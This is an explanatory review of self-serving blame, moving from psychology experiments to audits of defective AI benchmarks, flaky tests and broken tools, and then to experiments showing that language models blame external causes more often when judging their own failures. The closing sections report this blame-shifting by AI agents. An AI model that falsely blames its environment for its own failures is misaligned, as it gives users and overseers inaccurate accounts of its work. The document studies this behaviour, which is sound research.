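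Riess, Rosenfeld, Melburg and Tedeschi used this technique in 1981. Participants succeeded or failed on a test, then explained the result either on an ordinary questionnaire or while attached to the machine. The self-serving pattern was weaker with the machine, which suggests that some of the bias lay in what people were willing to say. It did not disappear, which suggests that people also partly believed their explanations. The paper's subtitle describes both effects as "Biased private perceptions and distorted public descriptions."

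With this technique, some participants may doubt the machine, and others may act more modest than they feel to be safe. But neither problem easily explains why people would keep making excuses they did not believe if they thought the machine could detect a lie.

Researchers can also compare what people say in public with what they say in private. If excuses are mainly meant for an audience, people should make fewer of them when their answers are anonymous. But in the experiments with group members and with participants from Eastern cultures, people were more self-serving in private.

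The two experiments show that a modest public account can hide a more flattering private one, so a reader cannot assume that someone who accepts blame believes they are at fault. Both experiments concern situations where modesty is valued, so they do not show that audiences generally reduce excuses. An employee who may lose a bonus, for example, faces a different audience from a student working in a group of classmates.

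People may also deceive themselves. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin tested this in three experiments. Some participants rated a task they had succeeded at as more important than one they had failed at. These participants also cheated on math problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. This is roughly what one would expect if they needed to believe their own excuse, since a straightforward liar would have less need of one.

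The second experiment repeated this result. People's answers to a questionnaire about their own tendency toward self-deception also did not predict who would cheat, so asking people directly seems to be of little use. However, von Hippel and colleagues measured how important people said a task was, which is only indirectly related to how they explain failure.

Shepperd and colleagues conclude that many self-serving explanations are sincere attempts to understand what happened and are probably not conscious. The evidence from the bogus pipeline and the private questionnaires supports their conclusion about sincerity. This is only partly reassuring to someone who has to act on an explanation, because a sincere person can be as wrong as a liar and may be more convincing.

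### Experiments with a correct answer

In the standard experiment, participants cannot find out why they failed. To measure how often people blame the wrong cause, researchers need a task in which they know the cause of each result and participants have some evidence about it.

Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, based such a task on the arcade game whack-a-mole. Participants had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen, and then learned whether they had succeeded. Success depended on hitting close enough to the center of the mole during some periods and was random during others. The periods lasted 28 trials on average and switched without warning. After every trial, participants said whether they thought the result came from skill or chance, and how confident they were.

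The researchers adjusted the required accuracy for each person so that success and failure would be about equally common in both kinds of period. But participants succeeded 56% of the time in the skill periods and 50% in the random ones, so a success was slight evidence of a skill period. If the two kinds of period were equally common, someone who knew only that they had succeeded should have put the probability of a skill period at 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.50), or about 53%. After a failure, the probability would be about 47%.

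Participants could do better than this by considering where they had hit the mole. A failure after a hit near the center suggests chance, while one after a hit near the edge suggests poor aim. The 66 participants identified the kind of period correctly in 65% of trials on average. The researchers excluded 15 people who had done no better than guessing or whose confidence ratings never varied, and analyzed the remaining 51.

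These participants said "skill" significantly more often after a success than after a failure. When they failed, they were more accurate in random periods than in skill periods, so their errors tended to involve blaming chance for their own poor aim. After a success, they tended to err by taking credit for luck. This is much stronger evidence of false blame than a difference between two groups' ratings, because the researchers knew what had determined each result.

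Okamoto and colleagues then used a mathematical model to investigate the cause. In the model, each person has an idea of how close to the center a hit must be to count. The values that best fit participants' answers implied a zone almost twice as large, on average, as the real one. Someone who believes the zone is that large will regard many poor hits as good ones. When the game marks those hits as failures in a skill period, the person concludes that the game is random. This is an honest mistake of the kind Miller and Ross had in mind, because the conclusion follows from what the person thinks they did.

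Participants also gave more weight to evidence from successes than from failures. The researchers compared versions of the model using AIC, which penalizes poor fit and added complexity, so lower scores are better. The full model scored 463.9. The score rose to 483.3 when the researchers weighted successes and failures equally, to 502.0 when they removed the general lean toward "skill" after a success, and to 525.5 when they assumed participants knew the true size of the zone. The overestimate of ability therefore mattered most, but the other differences also improved the fit.

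The researchers inferred the size of the zone from the same answers it is meant to explain, so it is less direct than a measurement of what people saw. Participants' confidence gives it some separate support. They were least confident about hits near the edge of their inferred zone, where they should have found it hardest to tell whether a hit was good.

Participants' confidence was little help in detecting false blame. They were generally more confident when they were right, but confidence tracked accuracy less closely when they failed in a skill period. Okamoto and colleagues report that participants were overconfident when blaming outside causes but not when crediting themselves with success. A person who says "I'm sure it was just bad luck" may therefore deserve less trust than their confidence suggests.

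### When the outside cause is another person

People treat some outside causes differently from others. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024), in *What to Blame?*, studied how people change their beliefs when a result depends on both their own ability and another factor, which in the main experiment was a teammate.

The University of Portsmouth's press release *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024) describes an experiment in which 426 students took a computerized quiz. Each student was then paired with either another person who had taken it or a virtual robot. The students received feedback on their team's performance and assessed both their own performance and their partner's. Later they could switch to a different partner, chosen at random.

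The correct answer here is how much the feedback should change a person's beliefs about the team, which depends on how much the feedback reveals, not on how pleasant it is. Students with a human partner gave more weight to good news, and so became too confident in themselves.

Participants gave more weight to good news about their partners as well as about themselves, even though blaming their partners for bad results could have protected their self-image. According to a summary of an earlier version of the research in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022), people updated more favorably about themselves than about their teammates but did not attribute bad results to the other player. Coutts had presented the research in 2018 under the title *No one to blame*.

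Overrating a partner can lead to poor decisions. Students with human partners were more reluctant to switch, even when a new partner might have been better. So a person can misjudge their own part in a failure without making an excuse that an observer could count.

With the virtual robot, students gave good and bad news similar weight and had more accurate beliefs about their performance. In a follow-up experiment, Coutts and colleagues replaced the teammate with a random factor, and people again updated their beliefs without bias. In another experiment, the distortion was greater when outcomes came from human actions.

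This seems to conflict with the mole game, where participants did blame chance for their own failures. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Students in the quiz experiment judged their ability from feedback about the team, whereas players in the mole game also had to judge a movement that took less than a second, and they misjudged it in their own favor. The bias in the mole game came largely from that misjudgment, which people had less opportunity to make in the quiz. Neither experiment supports a general rule that people blame whatever outside cause is available.

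Murad suggests that overconfidence may be less of a problem when employees work with a robot or an AI tool. But people may respond differently to a tool that holds a conversation and explains its mistakes than they did to a virtual partner in a quiz.

### Comparing a company's excuse with its competitors' results

Nobody can assign companies to good or bad markets at random, but comparing a company with its competitors is a partial substitute. If a company blames a weak market for its losses, other companies in that market should be struggling too.

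Michael Kimbrough and Isabel Wang used this idea in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* (2014). They examined how the stock market reacted when companies blamed outside causes for disappointing earnings or credited themselves for good ones. Companies that blamed outside causes suffered a smaller penalty when more of their industry peers also reported bad news. The penalty was also smaller for companies whose earnings usually moved with those of the industry and the wider market.

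The results were reversed for companies that took credit for good earnings. They received a larger reward when more of their peers had bad news, and when their earnings usually had less in common with those of the industry and the market. That makes sense, since a company that does well while its competitors do badly is less likely to have just benefited from a good market.

Suppose an airline's profits fall by 10% and it blames fuel prices. If its competitors' profits fell by 7% on average, and the airline is usually affected about as much as they are, shared conditions could explain about seven points of the fall, but the airline still has to explain the other three. If its competitors' profits rose, the excuse looks doubtful, unless the airline can show that it depends more on fuel than they do.

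Kimbrough and Wang's results show that investors do not simply accept or ignore excuses that sound self-serving, but they do not show how often those excuses were true. Investors could be wrong about a company, and a company and its competitors may all have made the same bad decision, such as buying too many aircraft. Even so, the comparison adds information that the company did not write, which shareholder letters alone cannot do.

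### How overconfidence distorts learning about the environment

The examples so far end with people explaining a result, but in practice people also act on their explanation, and what they do affects the next result. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) presents a mathematical model of what happens when someone who overestimates their own ability keeps learning about their environment in this way.

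The person in the model overestimates their ability and never revises that estimate. They otherwise reason correctly, using Bayes' rule. Their results depend on their ability, their actions, and a feature of the environment that they cannot observe directly. When results are worse than expected, they conclude that the environment is worse than they thought.

A simple example that fits the model's main conditions is a salesperson whose monthly sales are

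*a* + *θe* − *e*²/2

Here *a* is her ability, *e* is her effort (not the base rate in this example), and *θ* is how well her territory rewards effort. The last term means that working too hard eventually does more harm than good. An extra unit of effort adds *θ* − *e* to her sales, so she does best to set her effort equal to *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 10 and she initially believes this, but she overestimates her ability by 16. She chooses the right effort, 10, and expects to sell *a* + 16 + 100 − 50 = *a* + 66. She actually sells *a* + 50.

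Since she does not doubt her ability, she attributes the shortfall of 16 to *θ*. At an effort of 10, *θ* would have to be lower by 16/10 = 1.6, so she concludes that it is 8.4. She then reduces her effort to 8.4, because she thinks the territory rewards hard work less than she had believed. In general, after a month with effort *e*, the value of *θ* that would explain her sales is 10 − 16/*e*.

| Month | Effort | Expected sales | Actual sales | New belief about *θ* |
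|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | *a* + 66 | *a* + 50 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | *a* + 51.3 | *a* + 48.7 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | *a* + 48.8 | *a* + 48.2 | 8.02 |
| Eventually | 8 | *a* + 48 | *a* + 48 | 8 |

She settles at an effort of 8, where her sales match what she expects. More months of sales give her no reason to question her ability or her low opinion of the territory, though she is wrong about both. Heidhues and colleagues show that in their model even unlimited data would not expose the error, because the person predicts average results correctly.

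Being able to act on what she learned made her worse off. If she had been forced to keep her effort at 10, she would have kept believing that *θ* was 8.4, which is closer to the truth than 8, and kept selling *a* + 50. Instead she worked less, which lowered her sales, and she blamed the territory for that as well. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating. They also find that people end up further from the truth when choosing the wrong action does more damage, because they then have more damage to blame on the environment.

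The example leaves out two features of the full model: random variation affects each result, and the person takes all past results into account. With these included, beliefs would change more gradually. The main results also assume that a person can settle on only one belief. In the example, a *θ* of 2 would also match her expectations, so one has to assume she knows that *θ* is higher, say at least 4.

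Underestimating one's ability does less harm. If the salesperson thought her ability was 16 lower than it is, her first month's sales would be higher than she expected, and she would conclude that *θ* was 11.6. She would then work too hard, and disappointing sales would lower her estimate to about 11.4, where it would stay. Her sales would be about *a* + 49, a loss of one unit compared with two for the overconfident salesperson. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, too, the loss from underconfidence is limited, while the loss from overconfidence can be many times the size of the original mistake.

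Overconfidence does not always lead to bad decisions. If a team's output depends only on its members' effort and their total ability, someone who overrates their own ability will underrate their teammates' ability by the same amount. They will be right about the total, so they will choose the right amount of effort. Their teammates still get undeserved blame, but the team's results would not show it.

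The model largely supports Miller and Ross, since it produces persistent false blame from a person who treats all evidence fairly apart from one fixed belief. But it leaves some room for motives. Heidhues and colleagues partly justify the fixed belief by noting that many psychologists think people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. If so, pride may explain why the salesperson never questions her ability, even though she reasons sincerely about the territory.

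### Testing the model in the laboratory

Götte and Kozakiewicz tested these predictions with 171 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn. The participants took an IQ test and estimated how well they had done compared with others. They then had four attempts in each round to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess, they saw a score that depended on the hidden number, their guess and their relative performance on the IQ test. They also had tables showing which combinations of hidden number and IQ performance could have produced each score.

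An overconfident participant would expect a higher score than they received, and could respond by lowering either their opinion of their IQ performance or their estimate of the hidden number. As the model predicts, overconfident participants tended to blame the hidden number. As a result, they made worse guesses and moved further from the truth over time, with larger errors among the more overconfident. In a control group, scores did not depend on the participants' guesses, and the difference between the groups confirmed that feedback on their own actions was responsible.

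The effect was smaller than the model predicts because some people changed their opinion of themselves. The share of participants with an accurate view of their IQ performance rose from 7.6% before the task to 25% afterwards. Still, almost 80% of those who started out overconfident remained so.

Götte and Kozakiewicz also ran a version with 155 participants in which the score depended on a stranger's IQ performance. They matched each participant with someone who had reported similar beliefs about their own performance. This comes close to the experiment needed to settle the dispute between motives and expectations, because people could be similarly overoptimistic in both versions but had their own pride at stake in only one. Overconfident participants showed much less self-defeating learning about a stranger than about themselves, partly because they were willing to lower their opinion of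 the stranger's ability.

Underconfident people corrected their view more often when it concerned their own ability than when it concerned a stranger's. A defender of the cognitive theory could reply that people know more about themselves than about a stranger, and so have good reason to hold firmer beliefs about themselves, but that should have made underconfident people slower to revise those beliefs too. People revised their opinion of themselves more readily when the news was good, which is difficult to explain without a motive. The two versions took place a year apart, so the comparison is not as clean as one between randomly assigned groups.

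*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020) reports another experiment, which dealt directly with blaming a test. Participants answered five sets of questions without knowing what proportion of their correct answers would be marked as correct. An overconfident person who receives a low score may decide that the marking is unreliable. The estimated effect was in this direction but small. Overconfident participants lowered their estimate of the proportion by one percentage point at each update, so someone who started at 90% would have ended the experiment at 85%.

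People outside the laboratory can often change their environment, for instance by finding a new job or a different teacher. In *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021) study a model in which people can also revise their opinion of themselves. Overconfident people in the model blame outside causes too much and become dissatisfied with their environment too easily. They then try other environments, and the results gradually correct their overconfidence. For example, a salesperson who does badly in one territory can blame the territory, but that explanation is harder to believe after she does equally badly in four others.

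This correction only works if people move. In Coutts and colleagues' study, overconfident students thought too highly of their partners to want new ones, so they gave up a chance to learn how much they themselves had contributed to the team's result.

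## How often tools, tests and instructions really are at fault

To judge an agent's complaint about its environment, a user needs to know roughly what share of failures environments cause. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of automatically marked tasks that developers use to compare models. Outsiders can often read a benchmark's instructions, run its tests and look for defects, and in 2026 several groups did so on a large scale. Most of them counted defective tasks, though, and the share of tasks that are defective can be very different from the share of failures that the environment causes.

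### Coding tests that reject correct work

The 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of the report or request and the project's code from before the fix. It changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

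OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the problems, only one particular way of writing the solution could pass the tests. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. Another 5.1%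 had other defects. An agent that failed one of these problems would be right to blame the test, but it could only guess that the test was at fault, because the tests are hidden.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This time an automated filter did the first screening, and it used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and as a group they judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed,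 so both counts may miss some defects.

Some of these defects could not excuse a failure, because OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers most often chose this label for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the share of the benchmark with defects that could excuse a failure is about 25% according to the engineers and 23% according to the agent review. These figures are rough because one task can have several defects.

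OpenAI's own models take these tests, so the company has some interest in finding fault with them, and an outside estimate is useful. In the comments on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who had audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That is lower than OpenAI's headline figure but close to what remains of it after excluding the tasks with lenient tests.

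### Why selection matters

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified is so high because it covers only the 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and such problems are more likely to be defective. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. That 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

The share of failures that defects cause also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that a share *d* of tasks is impossible because of defects, and that the agent solves a share *s* of the sound ones. Then the base rate is

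*e* = *d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to 500 tasks, 82 of them impossible.

| Sound tasks the agent solves | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on impossible tasks | Base rate *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 209 | 82 | 28% |
| 80% | 84 | 82 | 50% |
| 90% | 42 | 82 | 66% |
| 98% | 8 | 82 | 91% |

As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes of their own, but the broken tasks stay broken. Their complaints about the environment should therefore become more credible, even if they are no more honest than before.

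The real base rates will be lower than those in the table, because a defective task is not always impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

### Errors outside coding

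FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before publishing corrected scores.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12. Selection does not explain this figure as it does the 59.4%, because the review was not limited to problems that models had failed. But correcting a problem does not always change which answers are right, so correct answers may have been marked wrong on fewer than 42% of the problems.

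In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the instructions, set-up and tests of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major defects, meaning ones that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding and 20.6% in tasks for tool-using agents, but above 40% in medicine and safety, where grading is often more complicated.

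Each of these reports is a model's claim that something in the environment is broken, and some are wrong. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including partly correct ones. If those shares held for all the major findings, the true rate would be between 19% and 23%. That range is uncertain because the 56 findings came from only 12 prominent benchmarks. Such audits also miss defects. In a separate check, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 14 of the 21 defects that one benchmark's maintainers had independently repaired.

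### Counting failures instead of tasks

The most direct evidence on the base rate comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The study started with 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failed, in which agents operated websites and desktop software.

Two models from different companies separately judged every attempt, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed, and the human reviews decided the final labels for these.

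In 16 cases (10.7%) the agent had completed the task but the test rejected the result. In another seven (4.7%) the task was broken. One task required a battery percentage from a virtual machine that had no battery data, and other agents ran into search engines that no longer worked or that required visitors to prove they were human. Together these 23 cases make up 15.3% of the failures (95% confidence interval about 10% to 22%). The reviewers attributed 122 failures to the agents and could not decide on the remaining five.

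The rate was 21.7% for two of the benchmarks and zero for a third, WorkArena, which tests routine office tasks in business software. These differences are uncertain because each benchmark contributed only 23 to 57 failures. Zero out of WorkArena's 24 failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

On the 104 attempts that all four reviewers examined, the share each blamed on the test or task ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. When Dong and colleagues took away the screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A reviewer who sees only part of the record may therefore blame the agent too often.

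### Broken tools

The benchmarks discussed so far mostly have problems with their tests, but a user is at least as likely to hear that a tool or website failed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark whose time limits later needed adjusting. They combined users' complaints, reviews by AI agents and reruns of the reference solutions, and human maintainers approved the repairs.

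They found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair. Twelve had stopped working properly because a software package, website or online service had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had set-up problems, such as memory limits so tight that even the reference solution could reach them. Some tasks had more than one problem.

Other benchmarks that use real websites have similar trouble. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark where agents could not solve tasks because of limits on how often they could contact its websites. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes agents that planned the right steps but failed because a website had closed or a tool could not read an audio or video file. People doing the same tasks rarely had trouble with unstable tools.

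Published scores can hide many such faults. Before analyzing why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues removed the roughly 27% of all attempts that ended in infrastructure errors, such as crashes, failed logins and interruptions at the model provider. In everyday use, many of these attempts would look as if the agent had never finished.

Researchers' labels can make tools look worse than they are. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) lists "tool failure" in 95.4% of unsuccessful runs, but it uses that label when the agent left out an entry in a calendar, notes or email program, wrote only part of it, or put it in the wrong place. The tools may have worked correctly in those runs, so the 95.4% figure is not a base rate for environment faults.

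A broken tool doesn't always make failure unavoidable. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents that failed while using unreliable tools received a short hint about what was wrong, and the hint alone turned most of the failures into successes. Whether the original failures were the environment's fault depends on whether a competent agent would have noticed the problem without help. A user who knows that a tool is broken can often prevent the failure by telling the agent.

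On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time. The same model could often finish on time with the faster harness, so the original limit was long enough for a competent attempt at those tasks. The limit therefore does not meet the definition of an environment fault, even though raising it would often have helped.

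### Instructions that leave something out

*TestJack* (2026) reports underspecified instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks (25.7%) in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. It counts a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions do not state it and most models that otherwise pass the task ignore it. DeepSWE's creators wrote the instructions from scratch and reviewed them, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

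In 16 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks (18%), the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one task was to speed up a database query, but its test also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a condition missing from the instructions.

These rates measure how often instructions are unclear, whether or not that makes agents fail. *TestJack* closely examines two of the ambiguous DeepSWE tasks, and every attempt it audited on both tasks passed the official tests, even though the agents had chosen a different reading from the one in the reference solution.

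To measure the effect of a missing detail, researchers need the same task with and without it, so *Ambig-SWE* (2025) takes detailed problems from SWE-bench Verified and creates vaguer versions. Requests that were vague from the start have no complete version to compare with. Most requests at work also lack one, and they are probably vaguer than benchmark instructions. But an agent at work can often ask what the user meant, so a vague request is a weaker excuse there.

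### Tests that pass and fail on the same code

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. It may depend on something variable, such as timing or a network connection. Programmers dealt with flaky tests long before AI agents did, and large software projects have measured how common they are.

At Google, almost 16% of tests showed some flakiness, but 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test, according to *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022). This is another selection effect, because reliable tests fail only when something is really wrong, which leaves flaky ones to account for most new failures. The rate can be much lower elsewhere: *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) cites a study of open-source projects in which flaky tests caused 13% of failed builds (builds are automatic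 runs that assemble and test a program).

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Of 24,820 tests that had failed at least once, 22,477 (91%) had only ever failed because they were flaky. A programmer who dismissed every failing test as flaky would be right about most of them but would miss every real fault.

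Automatic detectors misclassified 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. Knowing a test's history does not solve the problem either, since 1,974 of the 2,415 tests that revealed a real fault had been flaky in other builds. An agent that says a failing test is "known to be flaky" may therefore be right about the test and still have broken the code.

### Defects that did not cause the failure

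The same caution applies to the benchmark audits, because an agent can fail a task with a flawed test for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Buchanan and colleagues ran agents on the 28 defective Terminal-Bench tasks before and after the repairs, and comparing the results can show how often this might happen.

| Task | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| One program valid in both C and Python | 5.0% | 80.0% |
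| Segmenting images of cells | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| Training a text classifier | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Converting a statistical program to Python | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Fixing the layout of a document | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The repairs made a large difference to the first two tasks, where the tests had been rejecting valid solutions, and almost none to the next two. Agents did worse on the last task after the repair because the broken version had accepted wrong answers.

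Averaged over all 28 defective tasks, the pass rate rose from about 35% to 48% after the repairs, so failures fell by only about a fifth overall. This probably understates the harm the defects did, since some repairs made the tests stricter. Some agents may also have had problems of their own that would have made them fail anyway, as in the earlier example of the endless loop on a crashed server. So even when a task has a defect, it takes a separate check to show that the defect caused a particular failure.

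### From the base rate to the precision of blame

The base rate *e* can now be combined with the agent's reporting rate *h* and false-blame rate *f*. In a share *eh* of all failures, the environment is at fault and the agent reports it. In a share (1 − *e*)*f*, the agent is at fault but blames the environment. The precision of blame is the first share divided by the total:

precision = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

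Suppose an agent reports 80% of real environment faults (*h* = 0.8) and blames the environment for 30% of its own failures (*f* = 0.3). Both values are invented. The table below applies them to 1,000 failures at each of four base rates, three of which come from the audits.

| Base rate *e* | Correct complaints | False complaints | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (illustrative) | 80 | 270 | 23% |
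| 15.3% (failures of computer-use agents) | 122 | 254 | 33% |
| 30% (broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro) | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| 59.4% (often-failed problems in SWE-bench Verified) | 475 | 122 | 80% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, but its complaints go from mostly false to mostly true. With these values of *h* and *f*, a complaint is more likely to be right than wrong once *e* exceeds *f* / (*h* + *f*), or about 27%.

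The last two rows are probably too favorable to the agent, because they use the share of tasks that are defective as the share of failures that defects caused. The repairs to Terminal-Bench suggest that many failures on defective tasks have another cause. The 15.3% figure does not have this problem, so it is a reasonable starting point when a user knows nothing else about the task. It comes from one modest sample, so anything from 10% to 25% would be defensible.

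A user's starting estimate that the environment is at fault should be higher if the agent nearly always succeeds at similar tasks, if several good agents have failed the same task, or if the work depends on websites that change. It should be lower if the system is stable and other people have recently completed the same task.

A high base rate also means that the environment may often be at fault even when the agent does not blame it. At a base rate of 59.4%, the agent in the example does not blame the environment for 403 of its 1,000 failures, but the environment caused 119 of those 403 (about 29%). At a base rate of 10%, the environment caused only 3% of the failures that the agent does not blame on it.

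How often the agent wrongly blames the environment can matter as much as the base rate. If *e* stays at 15.3% but the agent blames the environment for 5% of the failures it caused instead of 30%, precision rises from 33% to 74%.

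## Experiments on whether language models shift blame

The false-blame rates in the last example were invented. Measuring a real rate would require giving a model failures with known causes and recording which cause it names. Researchers have seldom done this, and have more often compared how a model explains the same failure from two positions, or how it divides blame with a partner. Like the standard experiment on people, these studies show which causes explanations tend to favor, but provide much less evidence about how often the explanations are wrong.

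### The same failure in two roles

Li and colleagues built the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark to test whether a model's explanation of a failure depends on its assigned role. It contains 200 short records of failed tasks from ten areas, including coding, translation, customer service and data analysis. In half of the records, a person asks an agent for something, and in the rest, one agent plans the work and another carries it out. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the records and was instructed to leave the cause of each failure open to debate. One record involves the request to "clean up the code".

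Each model in the experiment judged every record twice, once as the actor, after reading that it had done the work itself, and once as the observer, after reading that it was reviewing another agent's work. The record was the same both times, and the model had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

Li and colleagues published how many records had each combination of answers. In the agent-agent records, GPT-5.1 chose an external cause only as actor in 23 cases, only as observer in 3, in both roles in 32 and in neither in 42. It therefore chose an external cause in 23 + 32 = 55 cases as actor and 3 + 32 = 35 as observer. The table gives the same calculation for all six models.

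| External causes chosen, out of 100 | Agent-agent: actor | Agent-agent: observer | Human-agent: actor | Human-agent: observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55 | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 44 | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 45 | 20 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 38 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 39 | 45 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 68 | 47 | 23 | 8 |

Every model blamed external causes more often as the actor than as the observer. The gap was 13 to 26 points in the agent-agent records and 4 to 25 points in the human-agent records. Malle's review found a gap in the same direction when people explain negative events.

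Models sometimes change their answers at random, but such changes should go in both directions about equally often. GPT-5.1 changed its answer on only six human-agent records, five in the expected direction and one in the other. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so those records are weak evidence that the role affected GPT-5.1. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the other eleven gaps.

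Li and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is smaller in more capable models but does not disappear. GPT-5.1 fits this pattern in the human-agent records. In the agent-agent records, however, its gap was 20 points, compared with 13 for GPT-5, so capability alone does not seem to explain the difference.

The gap also does not show which role distorts the explanation. For the human-agent records, the generator had to write instructions for a helpful assistant and for a quality-assurance reviewer. A reviewer's job is to find faults, so the observer may have been too harsh on the agent, rather than the actor too easy on itself. A third version in which the model read the record without a role would have helped to separate these possibilities.

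The models were also judging a record that GPT-5.1 had written, which they were told to treat as their own, rather than work they had done themselves. An agent that has spent an hour on a task can refer to its own plans, commands and error messages, which could make its explanation better informed or more defensive.

The external cause was usually the request itself. In coding it was vague requirements, in mathematics a badly formulated problem, and in data analysis poor data. The results therefore apply more directly to an agent that blames its instructions than to one that says a server was down. Li and colleagues deliberately left the causes open, so any of GPT-5.1's 55 external answers could be a reasonable reading of the record rather than false blame.

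### Blaming itself instead of the user

The models were much more likely to say that the agent was at fault when a human user gave the instruction. In the actor role, GPT-5.1 blamed external causes in 55 agent-agent records but in only 5 human-agent records. It chose an internal cause in both roles for 94 of the 100 human-agent records. The difference was smaller for the other models.

One explanation is that models learn to defer to users. Li and colleagues say that models tend to side with the user and that this pattern needs further investigation.

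Another possible explanation is that the human-agent records contain more failures that a reasonable judge would blame on the agent. The instructions for writing these records called for a request that looks normal but leaves out a constraint "that seems obvious to a human." If the constraint is obvious, a competent agent should probably have guessed it or asked about it, so blaming the agent is fair.

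Because the two sets contain different records, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from deference. A better test would use the same records in both sets and change only whether the request came from a person or another agent.

Models also rarely blamed the task in a different experiment, where some blame would have been justified. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its writer's age and sex. The most formal answer came from a 17-year-old, and the most casual from a 45-year-old man. After each attempt, Lee revealed the true writers and asked what had led the model to its choices.

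Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. Some models had made no mistake to explain, but in the version without background information, 136 of 219 attempts had at least one wrong match. Lee had chosen the three answers because their style goes against stereotypes about age, so there would have been some justification for calling the text misleading.

Lee's evidence is limited because the question asked about the model's own reasoning, which invites an answer that names an internal cause. Lee also identified blame by searching for particular wordings, which can miss blame expressed in other words, and used only three short texts.

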